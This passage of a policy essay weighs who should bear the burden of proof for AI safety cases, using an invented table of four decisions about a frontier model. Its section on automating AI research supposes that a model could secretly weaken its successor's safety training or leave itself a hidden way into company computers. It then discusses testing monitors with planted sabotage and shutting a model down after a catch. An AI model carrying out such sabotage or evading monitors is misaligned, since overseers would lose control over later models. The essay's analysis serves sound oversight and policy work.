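If wrongly allowing the step would be as bad as wrongly blocking it, the threshold is 50%, and the side with slightly better evidence should win. If wrongly allowing it would be 1,000 times as bad, the threshold is about 0.1%, and only strong evidence of safety should be enough. Criminal courts similarly require proof beyond reasonable doubt because they consider convicting an innocent person worse than acquitting a guilty one.

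When mistakes would do little harm and can be reversed, critics or regulators can reasonably bear the burden of proof, provided the developer has to disclose what it knows. California's SB 53 works roughly this way. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, explains that the law relies on companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence, while government bodies check the claims. The law is meant to produce evidence for later rules, so it is much less suitable for a step that could do irreversible harm before anyone has learned from it.

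The burden of proof should move to the developer when a step cannot be undone, or when tests can no longer rule out a dangerous ability. Buhl and colleagues also support this on practical grounds, because developers know more about their models than regulators do and the few companies at the frontier can afford the work. The burden can become lighter with experience. As the frontier advances, regulators could turn the best safety cases into precise rules for models that have fallen behind it.

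Whoever bears the burden of proof should not also decide how much evidence is enough. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) points out that developers still choose what "safe" means, which tests count as conclusive and when to stop testing. It proposes making them disclose these choices publicly, without dictating what they choose. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, goes further and concludes that the government, answerable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept. It lists ten gaps in Britain's rules, including the lack of any definition of acceptable risk, any requirement for evidence before release and any power to stop a model.

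### An illustration: one model, four decisions

The table applies the approach to four things a developer or its customers might do with an imaginary frontier model. The requirements and numbers that follow are also invented. The model writes well, knows a great deal of medicine and can do, without help, research that would take an engineer several days. Testers cannot yet rule out that, without its safeguards, it would help a trained biologist make a dangerous virus.

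| Decision | Worst credible harm | Reversible? | Evidence required | Who judges | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer a writing assistant online | Small errors for millions of people, provided a filter blocks dangerous biology | Mostly | Gradual release; attacks on the filter by outside experts | The developer, with an AAL-1 audit | Experts repeatedly get past the filter |
| Recommend drug doses in a hospital | Deaths of patients, usually one at a time | Not for the patient, but the hospital can stop | A trial in that hospital; a pharmacist's check on every dose | The hospital and the medical regulator | Too many wrong doses, or an untested change to the model |
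| Publish the weights | An epidemic | No | Tests without safeguards, after retraining for harmful use | A government body, using an AAL-2 audit or better | Clear help to the testers, or inconclusive results |
| Automate the developer's AI research | Loss of control over later models | At first, but perhaps not later | Containment; trials with planted sabotage; continuous outside access | A government body, advised by embedded evaluators | Undetected sabotage in a trial, or a serious unexplained incident |

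The writing assistant does not need to discuss laboratory methods for growing viruses, so the developer can use a crude filter that blocks the whole subject. The filter will annoy some biology students, but it is separate from the model and simple enough to test. Once it works, most remaining mistakes are small, such as an invented quotation in a letter, but they add up. If one document in 100,000 harms somebody slightly and people write 50 million documents a day with it, the assistant causes 500 small harms daily. The developer should track complaints but need not prove in advance that no such harms will occur.

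**The hospital** faces a known hazard that it can measure. Doctors and nurses already get about 1% to 2% of doses wrong, but people may demand much more of machines. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a judgment that deaths caused by self-driving cars are 100 times less tolerable than those caused by human drivers. On the same scale, the model could give at most one wrong dose in 10,000. To show this, by the rule of three, it would need to make 30,000 recommendations in a row without a mistake. If the hospital makes 1,000 recommendations a day, the model could do this in 30 days by running silently alongside staff, while pharmacists checked its answers and no patient received a dose because of them. Testing in the hospital itself would avoid the mistake made with Epic's sepsis tool, which performed better in internal tests than on the wards.

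The trial would cover only that version of the model. If the developer updated it every month, the hospital would need either a frozen version or a shorter trial of each update. The developer could explicitly exclude drug doses from its safety case, leaving the hospital or a medical software company to make the safety case for that use.

Publishing a model's weights removes most of the arguments that it is safe. A filter on the developer's servers no longer helps, and users can train the model to stop refusing. The developer is left mainly with an inability argument, so testers must remove the safeguards, retrain the model on dangerous material and see whether it can then help someone cause harm. They must also allow for improvements that other people will make later. This margin has to be much larger than for an online model, where the developer can write a new safety case when improvements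 exceed it. Once the weights are published, a new case would come too late to change anything.

In this illustration the tests are inconclusive, so the developer should wait before publishing the model. It could offer the model online for a year while researchers compared how novices and biologists performed with and without it. If they found no meaningful help, or if society's defences had improved enough, the developer could then publish. The delay would somewhat disadvantage independent researchers and small companies, but the developer could still publish later, and publication cannot be undone.

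A developer can use a model to automate its own research without releasing it, so rules that apply only to releases would miss this use. In *Attaching requirements to model releases*, Greenblatt estimates that most of the risk from AI probably comes from use inside the company. A model that wrote much of the code for its successor could weaken the successor's safety training or leave itself a hidden way into the company's computers. Engineers could undo this if they noticed early, but perhaps not after several generations of models had built on the flaw.

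The developer can test its monitoring by having a team plant sabotage and counting how much of it the monitors catch. What happens after a catch matters as much as the catch rate. Suppose the monitors catch 99% of attempts. If the developer blocks each attempt and lets the model carry on, then over 100 attempts the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If the developer shuts the model down the first time it catches a sabotage attempt, the chance that any attempt succeeds is only 1%. This assumes that real sabotage is as easy to catch as planted sabotage, which may be false for a model cleverer than the team. It also assumes that the developer will follow through, so the evaluators should ask in advance who will shut the model down and whether the company has ever shut one down when doing so was expensive.

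### Is grading too lenient?

Critics who fear catastrophe can object that grading requires the strongest evidence where evidence is hardest to get. Nobody can yet carry out the audit that automated AI research seems to require, and control and trustworthiness arguments are less developed than inability arguments. A company and its regulator may then accept the best evidence available and call it proportionate, so that the most dangerous step goes ahead on weak evidence with official approval.

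This would be a likely misuse of grading. To prevent it, regulators need to set the limit according to the possible harm before they see the evidence, and treat missing evidence as a reason to refuse. For automated research, that may mean allowing today's models, whose limited abilities provide some protection, and refusing a much stronger model until better methods exist.

A developer could also divide a dangerous step into many small ones, each with a low grade. Ten training runs that each make a model slightly better may together produce the jump that a regulator would have refused. Greenblatt suggests reporting every three months instead of at each release, and having safety measures strong enough for any model the company might reasonably train in the next six months. Regular reports would reveal gradual improvement, but the six-month margin works only if progress stays fairly steady.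 If AI research sped up sharply, three months between reports could be too long.

He considered requiring evidence before any internal use but was reluctant, because companies would resist and staff would rush the documents. A commenter added that strict checks before release might lead a company to keep its best model secret. Those are good reasons to cover internal use explicitly, because a rule that applied only to public release would reward secrecy.

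### Is it still too strict for a general tool?

People who share Ng's and Howard's concerns can object instead that this standard is too strict. It requires an outside audit even for the writing assistant, although nobody audits word processors. A developer must investigate viruses and sabotage before it can sell a tool that helps people write letters, and the costs favour large companies.

The burden is smaller than it looks because many products can share the work. The developer tests the model's dangerous abilities once, and a company that builds an online tool with the model only has to check its own use. An AAL-2 audit would cost about $1 million, or about 1% of the $100 million that Howard thought it took to train a frontier model in 2023. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) also argue in *Assurance 2.0* that better assurance can help innovation, although engineers often see it as a hindrance.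 A hospital is more likely to buy a tool for drug doses if someone has shown that it works. Assurance would not do much to sell a writing assistant, which people will buy anyway.

Safety cases have drawbacks beyond the audit fee. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that safety cases give companies less legal certainty than fixed rules, because approval depends on the regulator's judgment, and that outsiders may struggle to check long, partly secret documents. The uncertainty would hurt small companies most. Regulators could spare many of them this uncertainty by exempting models no more capable than ones that have been public for some years, and by giving models just behind the frontier a short list of fixed requirements.

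None of this would remove the burden from open release. A university that wanted to publish the weights of a new frontier model would have to meet a stricter standard than a company that offered the same model online, even if the university was more careful and sought no profit. This is because the university could not recall the model if the tests had missed something.
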